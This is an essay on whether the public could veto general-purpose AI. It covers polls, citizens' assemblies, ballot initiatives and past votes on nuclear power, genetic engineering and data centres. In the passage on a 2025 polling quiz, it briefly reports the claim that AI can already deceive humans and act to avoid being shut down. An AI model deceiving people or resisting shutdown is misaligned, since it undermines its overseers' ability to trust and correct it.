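Biologists have recently tried to stop another technology, mirror bacteria, before it exists. The molecules of life are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Natural proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. If it could feed itself in the wild, it might spread without limit.

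The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for research aimed at creating them. These recommendations apply to research towards the bacteria, an earlier stage than most germline bans cover. As with gene editing, the scientists wanted useful work to continue, in this case on individual mirror-image molecules, which can't reproduce and might make long-lasting drugs. Some of the scientists, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had worked towards mirror cells themselves and stopped.

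Their appeal was voluntary, and most of the factors favoured it. Few laboratories were attempting the work, success was probably at least a decade away, nobody was selling a product, and an army would have little use for a germ that might kill its own side. Timing also helped. Boy Vijlbrief, a medical ethicist, described the Collingridge dilemma to Undark. While a technology is new, society can still steer it but knows too little to steer it well. By the time people understand it, it may be too widespread to change. Adamala and her colleagues accepted the risk of being wrong about mirror life while stopping was still easy. ChatGPT already had millions of users when the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause in 2023.

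## Asking the public through polls and citizens' assemblies

The organisers of the 2015 summit on gene editing asked for "broad societal consensus" but put nobody in charge of finding out whether it existed. The cheapest way to look for one is an opinion poll. Pollsters have questioned Americans about advanced AI many times since 2023, and most respondents are uneasy about it. Whether they want a ban depends heavily on how the pollster words the question.

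### What Americans tell pollsters

The best-known result comes from a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its Statement on Superintelligence. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 American adults by text message and online panel in autumn 2025. According to the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Transformer reports that 30% said never and 34% would wait for confirmation of safety.

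Respondents were less opposed to what the pollsters called expert-level AI, meaning autonomous systems that match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. This is close to most definitions of AGI. Only 17% would never allow it, and another 40% would wait for proof of safety.

Just 5% wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". The institute describes them as the supporters of the status quo, and its president, Max Tegmark, said in Hardin's press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the finding. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 16% of adults would let companies develop superhuman AI either as quickly as possible or through normal business processes. About 11% must therefore have chosen normal business processes, which is arguably a fairer description of the status quo, but Tegmark counts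 them among his 95%.

A year later the same firm asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it.

In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling. The center is run by a news agency and a research institute at the University of Chicago, and has no obvious stake in the results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39% said they trusted neither. *Most Americans think artificial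 intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, and about half wanted the same for promoting innovation.

In October the Republican pollster Rob Schmidt's firm, Inquire, surveyed 501 likely voters in Iowa and 504 in Ohio about ten AI safety measures. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each measure had at least 73% support in both states. Government testing before release had 85% support in Iowa and 87% in Ohio. None of the measures in the published account would stop a company from building general AI.

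### How wording, sponsors and knowledge change the answers

The table compares how many people chose the strictest option in polls that offered different choices. The June 2026 figures come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters. The Quinnipiac University and CBS News figures come from Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026).

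| Pollster and date | Strictest option | What else people could choose | Share for the strictest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | No regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | Slow down, keep the pace, move faster | 30% |
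| CBS News, September 2026 | Stop development | Slow down, keep the pace, speed up | 12% |

Quinnipiac and CBS questioned American adults about a week apart. Quinnipiac gave people a reason to stop and a condition for starting again, and more than twice as many of its respondents chose to stop as in the CBS poll. Rethink Priorities found a smaller difference in 2023, when 51% supported a pause on AI research in its own survey, compared with 58–61% in surveys by the polling company YouGov. Rethink Priorities suggests its more neutral wording may explain the gap.

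The AI Policy Institute's two questions are the most useful for judging a veto, because the ban it asked about would hold general AI at about its present level. Voters preferred that ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but rejected it by 66% to 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. Yet 82% of the same voters agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. These answers are consistent, because the pollsters described the standards as including safeguards against AI evading human control. Voters could reasonably think that standards would keep them as safe as a ban while requiring them to give up less. A supporter of the ban would reply that nobody knows how to write such standards, an objection the pollsters didn't put to voters.

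Sponsors influence polls mainly by choosing the questions and the headline. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition, and the AI Policy Institute says it polls to inform policymakers. Inquire didn't disclose who paid for its polls in Iowa and Ohio, which asked whether the country should pass "reasonable" safety measures even if it isn't always first in AI, a wording few people would oppose. But sponsors didn't create the public's unease. In the five national polls Hendrix collected, most of them for news organisations, between 55% and 77% said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

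Respondents also know little about the subject. In the 2025 poll, Bryson Gillette gave people a quiz on what AI could already do, and only 24% got 12 or more of the 16 answers right. Among these high scorers, 79% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. The Future of Life Institute concludes that people who know more about AI demand tighter safeguards.

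But the quiz gave people points for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so it partly selected for people who already thought AI was dangerous. When people rated their own knowledge, the pattern was nearly the reverse. Of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, while opponents of superhuman AI were more likely than average to say they knew only the basics or nothing. Nobody can tell from these figures what a well-informed public would want.

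### Opposition alongside mass use

In the 2025 poll, 46% of respondents used AI tools at least weekly. Most opponents of superhuman AI had tried these tools, with only 27% saying they never had.

People can consistently use ChatGPT and oppose superintelligence, which nobody can use yet. They also use things they would like the law to limit. An employee may rely on a chatbot because her colleagues do, and still prefer that none of them had one. But use does show that people value the product, whereas a respondent gives up nothing by telling a pollster "never". None of these pollsters reported asking people whether they would give up the assistants they have.

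People may also want part of what general AI offers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over ten years, but 57% expected it to help medical research. Few people vote based on their views of AI. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

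The polls are good evidence that Americans want binding rules. They are fairly good evidence that Americans want superintelligence delayed, but weak evidence that people would reject general-purpose AI.

### How a citizens' assembly works

Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that polls provide only broad indicators of how the public may judge a proposal. A citizens' assembly is an attempt to find out what people think after they have had time to learn about the question. A smaller version is often called a citizens' jury or panel. The usual steps are these:

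1. A government or another sponsor sets the question and says what it will do with the answer.
2. Organisers send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen households. From the people who accept, they draw a second lot, so that the members match the population in age, sex, region and education.
3. The members hear evidence from experts and campaigners, and question them.
4. They discuss it in small groups with trained facilitators, often over several weekends.
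5. They draft recommendations and vote on them.
6. The sponsor replies.

Even a fair lottery can produce an unrepresentative group. Suppose the public is split 55 to 45 on a ban, as in the imaginary referendum. If members voted as they would have at home, the losing side would have a majority in about 13% of assemblies of 100 people and about a third of juries of 21. With 1,000 members, this would happen in fewer than one in a thousand assemblies. Matching members to the population by age and education helps only as much as those traits predict opinions on AI.

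Most people decline the invitation to join a citizens' assembly, and those who accept may be unusually interested in politics or in AI. Organisers can correct for this by also matching members to the public's known views, but they must then choose which poll to match. An assembly of 100 would need 64 members who think AI is developing too fast to match AP-NORC's poll, or 55 who want companies to slow down or stop to match the CBS poll.

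The choice of witnesses probably matters more than the lottery. Scholars disagree about whether extinction is a reasonable worry, so an assembly that hears mostly from safety researchers will differ from one that hears mostly from doctors and software companies. It helps to let both sides nominate witnesses and to let members call their own. Facilitators can also steer a discussion, though this is harder when observers are in the room.

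The sponsor of a citizens' assembly has the most control at the beginning, when it sets the question, and at the end, when it decides how to respond. If the question is how the country should use AI, members can hardly answer that the country shouldn't build it. And if the sponsor never promised a reply, it can praise the members and ignore their recommendations.

The blog post *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are good at judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and at reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately. It says they are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical failure or responding to an emergency, because they lack the time and specialised knowledge, and because the details might be dangerous to share. The post suggests that an assembly could decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency. By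 this reasoning, an assembly could sensibly recommend whether to refuse general-purpose AI, but it shouldn't judge whether a particular model falls under the ban.

### Asilomar and Cambridge

In the 1970s two very different groups considered whether scientists should continue recombinant DNA research, which involves splicing genes from one organism into another. Leading biologists had called for a voluntary halt to some of these experiments in 1974. The first group, about 140 scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with a few lawyers and journalists present. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. They had limited the agenda mainly to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical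 research, issued guidelines based on their work.

That summer Harvard was planning a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments that the guidelines allowed. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings, and the city council called for a three-month halt to those experiments and later extended it. The city manager appointed a review board of fewer than ten residents, including a nurse and an engineer, none of whom worked in the field. They spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 they recommended that the research go ahead under the federal guidelines and some extra local safeguards, and in February the council wrote their recommendations into law.

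Cambridge came closer to a democratic veto than Asilomar did. Its council answered to voters and had the legal power to stop the laboratories' work. The scientists at Asilomar had more expertise, but they were deciding on their own work and had no power to bind anyone. The Cambridge board is an imperfect model of a citizens' assembly, because an official picked its members, and a different official might have picked a more hostile board. The council also had authority over only one city. If the council had refused, Harvard's biologists could have worked in another city, and a company that trains general models could also move.

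### Juries on genome editing

Two citizens' juries have considered editing human embryos. In one, researchers gathered about two dozen people in Canberra for four days in 2021 and asked under what circumstances, if any, genome editing would be acceptable. The jurors set conditions and called for oversight rather than rejecting it outright. Nobody in government had promised to act on their report, and Australia kept its ban on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

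The British jury met near Cambridge, England, in 2022. Its 21 members were asked whether there were any circumstances in which the government should consider changing the law to allow the editing of embryos for serious genetic conditions. Seventeen said yes and four said no. But the organisers had deliberately chosen people with personal experience of genetic conditions, so the result doesn't represent the opinion of the country. That choice is defensible if the aim is to hear from those whom the ban affects most, since they understand its drawbacks. The government kept its ban too.

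These results give some reason to doubt that an assembly would reject general AI. After weighing the interests of particular families, the British jurors were willing to consider relaxing a ban that almost every professional body then supported. An assembly on general AI would presumably hear from patients as well.

### Panels on AI

In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, convened a panel of 60 people chosen by lot to discuss what they wanted from AI in Europe. The panel met in Brussels over three weekends, beginning in February, and drew up messages for politicians, which the presidency publicised. However, negotiators had agreed on the AI Act the previous December, so the panel had little chance of changing Europe's main law on AI.

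AI companies have consulted far more people. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, lists several of their exercises:

- In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas its answers were less biased than those of the standard model.
- The same year OpenAI paid ten teams to develop ways of collecting public input.
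- Meta held online discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment in virtual reality, and later two smaller forums on generative AI.
- In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users what they hoped to do with AI.

Landemore regards these as proof that large-scale consultation works. They also show that companies choose to ask how their products should behave. She points out that Anthropic's newest constitution for Claude came from a small internal team and some outside experts, with no role for the public.

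Canadian assemblies on democratic expression recommended a regulator for digital services and an ombudsperson, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. A coalition called the Citizens' Track on AI wants to bring community assemblies into the international talks on AI. In September 2026 it was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for these assemblies and had published no results.

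Nobody appears to have asked any assembly whether companies should build general-purpose AI at all. This isn't surprising, since a company has no reason to ask, and a government that has just passed a law to regulate AI has little reason to reopen the question.

Members of a citizens' assembly might raise AI safety themselves, but *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, argues that this is unlikely to happen by default in most assemblies outside a few countries. It also warns that an early assembly could fix opinion too soon. Its example is an imagined global assembly on the climate in the early 1970s, which might have concluded that air pollution was urgent and climate change could wait. Politicians could then have cited that conclusion for decades.

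### A global assembly on the pace of AI

The most ambitious proposal comes from Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. In 2023 they and Andrew Sorota argued in Fortune for choosing citizens at random to govern AI (*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*). Landemore would still like a global, in-person process that lasts several years and ends in a global citizens' assembly, ideally with local referendums along the way. But she thinks there may not be time, so in August 2026 she proposed three stages.

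In the first stage, the AI companies would ask their users what they want AI to do and what it should never do, and AI models would turn the replies into a draft charter within months. In the second, people would discuss the draft with each other online, helped by AI facilitators, and correct it. In the third, citizens' assemblies in every country would send their results to a global assembly, convened by the UN, that could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

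Landemore acknowledges serious weaknesses in the first stage. Users aren't representative of humanity, the models that would summarise their views have values of their own, and the laboratories control the models. The Economist compared 25 leading models with an international survey of values and found that the models' answers were often more extreme than the average respondent's.

Consulting the public through chatbots is also a problem for anyone who wants a veto to be possible, because it leaves out everyone who refuses to use one, and those people are more likely than most to want a ban. The companies would be running a consultation on whether their own product should exist. Industry capture would be hard to avoid even if every company behaved honestly, because the companies would decide whom to ask and build the tools that interpret the answers.

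In September, after several heads of AI companies had called for a slower pace, Landemore and Tang explained why a global assembly might help. They compare the race between the United States and China, and the race between companies, to the stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Hunters who stay together catch a stag, which feeds everybody for days. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only after losing confidence in the others.

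Suppose, for illustration, that a country gains 4 if it and its rival both slow down, 2 if it races, and 0 if it slows down while the rival races. If it thinks the rival will slow down with probability *p*, it expects to gain 4*p* from slowing down and 2 from racing, so it should slow down whenever *p* is above one half. The country therefore doesn't need to be forced to slow down if it has good reason to trust that its rival will too.

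Landemore and Tang argue that this trust requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators working inside the laboratories can provide some of the verification, but a rival government won't rely on people the laboratories brought in. The witness would be a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of the laboratories and national governments.

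The argument assumes that a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead. Suppose instead that a country gains 5 by racing while its rival slows down. Racing then brings 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* however likely the rival is to slow down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and more trust wouldn't solve it. Donald Trump seems to see the race this way. He told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Hendrix reports. Landemore and Tang may be right that a lead in a dangerous race is worth less than he thinks, but an assembly would have to persuade governments of that before they needed a witness.

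It is also unclear how ordinary citizens could act as witnesses. They can't inspect a data centre, so they would have to rely on the same evaluators and on intelligence agencies. They could perhaps judge whether the inspectors were independent. An assembly of 1,000 people that mirrored the world's population would have only about 40 American and 170 Chinese members. It could claim to speak for humanity but would have little influence over the two governments that matter most.

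Tang emphasizes asking people at several levels at once. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang told Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, that a global deliberation would need randomly selected assemblies, online and in person, alongside other methods. In another of the ministry's transcripts, Tang concludes from a survey of about 1,000 Americans, which OpenAI helped to run, that nobody wants the company to adjust a single culture for everyone in private. People who demand this kind of accountability may still be content for OpenAI to go on building AI.

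Others would give assemblies a more direct role in decisions. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have suggested that a global citizens' assembly should replace or join the appointed members of OpenAI's board, according to Democracy Without Borders. Such an assembly might have power over one company, but not over its competitors. DemocracyNext, a nonprofit that promotes assemblies, is doubtful about global ones and prefers local and regional engagement. That is more practical for deciding how a city uses AI, but a city can't slow the race to build general-purpose AI.

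A global assembly could not bind anyone. Landemore compares her charter to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which gained influence over decades, and she admits that many of its signatories violate it daily. A moratorium on general AI could hardly take that long, since OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra about a year apart. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* describes slowness as an advantage, because a pause for deliberation may lead to safer and more legitimate decisions. But deliberation slows the companies only if a government makes them wait for the result, as the council did in Cambridge.

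### When advice becomes law

Ireland provides the best example of an assembly whose advice became law. Abortion had been politically dangerous there for decades, and the constitution's Eighth Amendment made it illegal in almost all circumstances. In 2016 parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a Supreme Court judge, Mary Laffoy. They spent five weekends on abortion. In April 2017, 87% voted against keeping the amendment in full, and 64% thought abortion should be available for any reason. A parliamentary committee largely agreed with their recommendations. In a referendum in May 2018, voters removed the ban by 66% to 34%, and by the end of the year parliament had legalised abortion on request up to 12 weeks of pregnancy.

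Critics of the method still cite the assembly's seven replacement members, whom a recruiter found through acquaintances instead of selecting properly. They joined after the assembly had finished its work on abortion, so they couldn't have affected it, but the case shows how easily one careless recruiter can undermine a lottery.

France's experience was more disappointing. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 citizens chosen by lot how the country could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. He promised to pass their proposals to parliament, the voters or the regulators "without filter". After nine months they gave him 149. He immediately rejected three, including a lower speed limit on motorways, and ministers and parliament weakened or dropped many others. By the time a climate law passed in 2021, the citizens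 had given the government's response an average mark of about 3 out of 10.

Several differences help explain the two outcomes. The Irish assembly recommended one main change, which voters could accept or reject as a whole, while each French proposal had its own opponents in industry and parliament. Irish politicians also wanted help with a question they were afraid to answer themselves, and polls already showed wide support for some reform. Above all, the Irish constitution required a referendum, so once parliament agreed to hold one, ministers couldn't quietly weaken the result.

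A proposal to ban general AI would be a single question, as in the Irish case, if the government supplied a definition, but it would face strong commercial opponents, as the French proposals did. Congress or a parliament that seriously wanted an answer would have to ask the assembly whether anyone may build general models more capable than today's, let assembly members hear from companies and patients as well as safety researchers, and schedule its own vote before they met. It might also need to halt the largest training runs in the meantime so that companies couldn't finish the models before the assembly decided.

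## Putting the question to voters

The Irish assembly's advice on abortion became law only after the whole electorate had voted on it. A ballot measure puts a question to all voters. It is an initiative if citizens force the vote by petition to pass a law of their own, and a referendum if a legislature sends the question to voters or an existing law requires the vote. Americans also use "referendum" for a petition to overturn a law that a council or legislature has just passed.

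A ballot initiative may appeal to people who want to refuse general-purpose AI, because they can start one without politicians' consent. Campaigners have used ballot measures against nuclear reactors, genetically modified crops and, in 2026, data centres.

### From petition to ballot in Switzerland

Swiss citizens can propose almost any amendment to the federal constitution. The process has six steps:

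1. A committee of citizens writes the text, and the Federal Chancellery checks its form and title.
2. The committee has 18 months to collect 100,000 signatures.
3. Parliament checks that the text deals with one subject and doesn't break the few rules of international law that bind every state.
4. The government and parliament recommend a yes or a no, and parliament may offer a milder alternative.
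5. The country votes. To pass, the amendment needs a majority of all voters and also a majority in most of the cantons, the Swiss equivalent of states.
6. Parliament writes a law to carry out the amendment.

A coalition that launched the "Internet Initiative" in March 2026 is at the second step and has until September 2027 to collect its signatures, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss initiative launched for better protection of internet users*. Its amendment would require the government to protect fundamental rights online. It would cover companies whose AI generates content, as well as search engines and communication platforms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Swiss Federal Chancellery published Popular Initiative for Protection of Fundamental Rights*. It would regulate these companies but would not ban any kind of AI.

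Only about one initiative in ten succeeds, according to DW. Some fail despite winning a majority of votes. In 2020, 50.7% of voters wanted to make Swiss companies liable for abuses abroad, but most cantons voted no. Parliament can also weaken an amendment after it passes. Voters narrowly approved immigration quotas in 2014, but two years later parliament passed a law without them because they would have broken a treaty with the European Union.

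For AI, the worst problem may be how long the process takes. After the 18 months for signatures, parliament can take two and a half years to consider the text, and the government then has up to ten months to hold the vote. The whole process can take almost five years, so if the committee wrote a limit on training compute into its proposed constitutional amendment, the limit would probably be outdated by the vote.

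### In American states and towns

Citizens can propose laws in 21 American states, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. In California, the attorney general, an elected politician, writes the title and summary that people see when they sign the petition. According to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026), the campaign then has 180 days to collect the signatures of 546,651 registered voters, or about 3,000 a day.

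A campaign has to collect more signatures than the law requires, because officials discard those from people who aren't registered or who signed twice. When opponents of a data centre zone in Frederick County, Maryland, submitted 24,053 signatures, officials accepted 21,029, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. At that rate, a Californian campaign would have to collect about 625,000. Most statewide campaigns pay people to collect signatures, which can cost millions of dollars, so a popular idea without rich backers may never reach the ballot. Courts can also remove a measure after it has qualified, as California's Supreme Court did with a tax measure in 2024.

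A group called Conserve Ohio wants to amend the state's constitution to ban data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, which would prevent most modern ones, according to The VW Independent's *Data center ban won’t be on fall ballot* (2026). The group fell short of the roughly 413,000 valid signatures it needed for the November 2026 ballot, The Vindicator's *Voter issue on banning data centers in Ohio falls short of signatures* (2026) reports. It is now aiming for 2027, but record turnout in November has made its task harder, according to Kasler's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026). Ohio requires signatures equal to a tenth of the votes cast in the latest election for governor, so the high turnout, which included people voting against local data centres, raised the number needed.

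Local petitions need far fewer signatures, but officials can stop them in more ways. Ballotpedia records several attempts from early 2026:

- In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions left out the legal descriptions of the land.
- In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that voters had no right to a referendum on a data centre's tax incentives.
- In Mason, Michigan, residents petitioned against data centre rules that they considered too weak. The council repealed the rules, which cancelled the vote, and the mayor pointed out that it could pass them again at its next meeting.
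- In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed.

Opponents of a $6 billion data centre in Wilmington, Ohio, were more successful. They needed 1,122 valid signatures to challenge the rezoning of the land and filed 1,529. In November, voters refused to rezone any of the four sites on the ballot.

### Wording, rival measures and money

The meaning of a "yes" vote varies. In Austria's referendum on nuclear power, it meant starting a reactor, while in Italy's, it meant repealing laws that helped the industry. When Britain prepared to vote on leaving the European Union, the Electoral Commission found that a yes-or-no question about remaining a member might favour staying, so parliament adopted a choice between "remain" and "leave".

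Voters deciding on general AI would depend especially on the wording, since few would know which models a compute threshold covered. In California the summary also includes an estimate of the cost to the state. For a ban on general AI, officials would have to estimate the taxes that AI companies and their staff would no longer pay, and voters might find that figure more frightening than anything the companies said.

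A company can also sponsor a rival measure. In late 2025 people filed five initiatives to regulate AI in California, according to Ballotpedia (2025). One came from Jim Steyer, who runs the children's nonprofit Common Sense Media, and would have banned minors from using certain chatbots. OpenAI proposed its own measure on children's safety, which largely reflected existing law, according to CalMatters (2026). Both texts had a clause voiding any other AI safety measure that won fewer votes. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, if both had passed, the one with the larger majority would have become law. If 55% of Californians voted to ban general AI and 60% voted for a mild safety measure with such a clause, the ban would fail despite its majority.

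In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their ballot proposals. A critic quoted by LAist objected that if voters approved the merged measure, legislators would need a two-thirds majority to change it, which would make it hard for them to respond to new dangers. The same requirement would protect a ban on general AI from a legislature that wanted to weaken it, but it would also make a badly drafted definition hard to correct.

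Companies can spend as much as they like on these campaigns. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that states can't forbid corporations to spend money on ballot measures. The political scientist Elisabeth Gerber found in *The Populist Paradox* (1999) that business groups are much better at defeating initiatives than at passing their own. That would help AI companies defeat a ban, since unsure voters can vote no to keep things as they are.

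California's Proposition 37 of 2012 would have required labels on genetically modified food. A September poll found 61% in favour. Opponents, mostly food and seed companies, spent about $46 million to supporters' $9 million or so, and in November the measure lost with 48.6% of the vote. Supporters of a ban on general AI should therefore be wary of a large early lead in the polls. Switzerland now requires big campaigns to disclose their budgets, which the Swiss Federal Audit Office publishes in reports such as *Final figures for the popular vote on 30 November 2025*. Disclosure lets voters see who is paying, but doesn't limit the amount.

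Where the law sets a minimum turnout, opponents can win by staying at home. In 2005 large majorities of Italian voters chose to relax limits on fertility treatment and embryo research, but turnout was only about 26%, after Catholic leaders had urged people to abstain. The law required turnout of more than half, so the limits stayed.

### Past votes on nuclear power and genetic engineering

The table gives the share of voters who supported the restriction, whichever way they had to mark the ballot.

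| Vote | Restriction | Support | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 1976 | Strict conditions on nuclear plants (Proposition 15) | 33% | A milder law is still in force |
| Austria, 1978 | No start for the finished Zwentendorf plant | 50.5% | The ban is still in force |
| Sweden, 1980 | Close all reactors within about ten years | 38.7% | Parliament chose a slower exit, then abandoned it |
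| Italy, 1987 | Repeal three laws that helped nuclear power | 72–81% | All plants closed by 1990 |
| Sacramento, 1989 | Close the city utility's reactor | 53% | The reactor closed the next day |
| Switzerland, 1990 | No new reactors for ten years | 54.5% | The moratorium ran its full term |
| Switzerland, 1990 | Phase out nuclear power | 47% | Reactors kept running |
| Switzerland, 1998 | Broad limits on genetic engineering | 33% | Parliament passed a milder law |
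| Mendocino County, 2004 | No growing of genetically modified crops or animals | 57% | The ban is still in force |
| Switzerland, 2005 | No genetically modified crops on farms for five years | 55.7% | Parliament has extended the ban to 2030 |
| Italy, 2011 | Stop the return of nuclear power | 94% | A later government reopened the question |

Austria had already built the Zwentendorf plant when it held the vote, which opponents won by fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people who had no objection to the reactor probably voted against him. He stayed, and his party won the next election. Parliament banned nuclear power within weeks of the referendum and put the ban into the constitution in 1999. The plant never produced electricity. Austria could manage without the plant because it had plenty of hydropower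 and could burn coal or import electricity from neighbours with reactors.

Sweden offered voters three options, all of which involved eventually ending nuclear power. Line 1 and Line 2 would have expanded the country's nuclear programme from six running reactors to the planned 12, then closed them all when the economy allowed. Line 2 also included energy saving and public ownership of large power plants. Line 3 would have stopped the expansion and closed the six running reactors within about ten years. Line 2 won 39.1% of the vote, Line 3 38.7% and Line 1 18.9%.

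Politicians could read the referendum result as 97% for a phase-out or as 58% for doubling the number of reactors. The ballot had no option for keeping nuclear power permanently. Parliament set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor, but by then only two had closed, and that year it voted to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. Nuclear power supplied up to half of Sweden's electricity, so each government that came near the deadline had a strong reason to postpone it.

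Italians voted on nuclear power in 1987, a year and a half after the Chernobyl disaster. Their referendums can repeal laws but can't create new ones, so they could not vote directly to close the plants. They repealed a power to impose plant sites on unwilling towns, payments to towns that accepted plants, and the state electricity company's permission to take part in nuclear projects abroad. The government treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power and closed the plants anyway. Silvio Berlusconi's government later tried to bring nuclear power back, but voters stopped it in 2011, three months after the accident at Fukushima. In 2025 another government approved a bill to revive it. Under the same rule, Italians could repeal a subsidy for AI but couldn't use this kind of referendum to ban it.

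California's campaign lost badly in 1976, and voters in six other states rejected similar measures that November. But shortly before the California vote, legislators had passed their own laws to head off Proposition 15. One forbade new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. Fifty years later, the government still has not approved one, so the compromise has had much of the effect the campaign wanted.

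The Swiss proposal of 1998 would have banned genetically modified animals, the release of any modified organism into the environment, and patents on modified plants and animals. Researchers marched against it, and the drug industry, one of the country's largest employers, warned that jobs would go abroad. The moratorium of 2005 applied only to farming, not to laboratory research. Many farmers supported it because they saw a commercial advantage in selling food free of modified ingredients. A national research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no evidence that genetically modified crops harmed health or the environment, but parliament extended the moratorium.

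In Mendocino, a rural county in California, the pesticide and seed industry spent more than $600,000 opposing a ban on growing genetically modified crops, several times as much as the ban's supporters, and still lost. The text of the ban wrongly defined DNA as "a complex protein". The mistake did little harm because hardly anyone there wanted to grow the crops. A similar mistake in a law on general AI would give a company with billions of dollars at stake a reason to sue.

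### Which bans won and lasted

Voters were generally more willing to refuse something they didn't yet have than to give up something they did. The clearest comparison comes from Switzerland in 1990, when the same people voted on both questions about nuclear power on the same day. A majority accepted a ten-year halt to new reactors but refused to give up the existing ones. Swiss voters again refused to give them up in 2003 and 2016, but in 2017 they accepted a law that bans new reactors and lets the old ones run as long as they are safe.

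Italy and Sacramento are exceptions because their voters helped close working plants. But nuclear power produced only a small part of Italy's electricity, and Sacramento's reactor, Rancho Seco, broke down so often that its customers, who owned it through the city utility, had paid a great deal for little power. Accidents also helped opponents of nuclear power. Besides Chernobyl and Fukushima, there was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which led Sweden to hold its vote.

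The bans that lasted required little sacrifice. Austrians still had electricity, and Swiss supermarkets had little demand for modified food. Sweden's phase-out failed because each closure would have been expensive. No one can predict a vote on AI from these few cases, since nearly all were in rich countries and local politics affected every one. Still, they suggest that a vote to withdraw today's general models would probably fail, while a vote to temporarily halt more capable ones would have a reasonable chance of passing. Even the halt might be hard to keep up, because voters could watch other countries using the models they had refused, whereas Swiss shoppers could hardly notice the absence of modified maize.

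### The data centre votes of 2026

Port Washington, a small city in Wisconsin, held the first American referendum against data centres in April 2026 (Katzenberger, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, 2026). Residents voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require the city to get voters' approval before creating large tax districts of the kind that help to finance such projects. The requirement applies only to future projects, so it did not stop the one that prompted the vote. In June, Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, went much further, with a measure described as a permanent ban and the first in the state (Baustin, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*, 2026). It passed with 86% of the vote, although at least one project was nearly ready to build (CP&DR, *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*, 2026).

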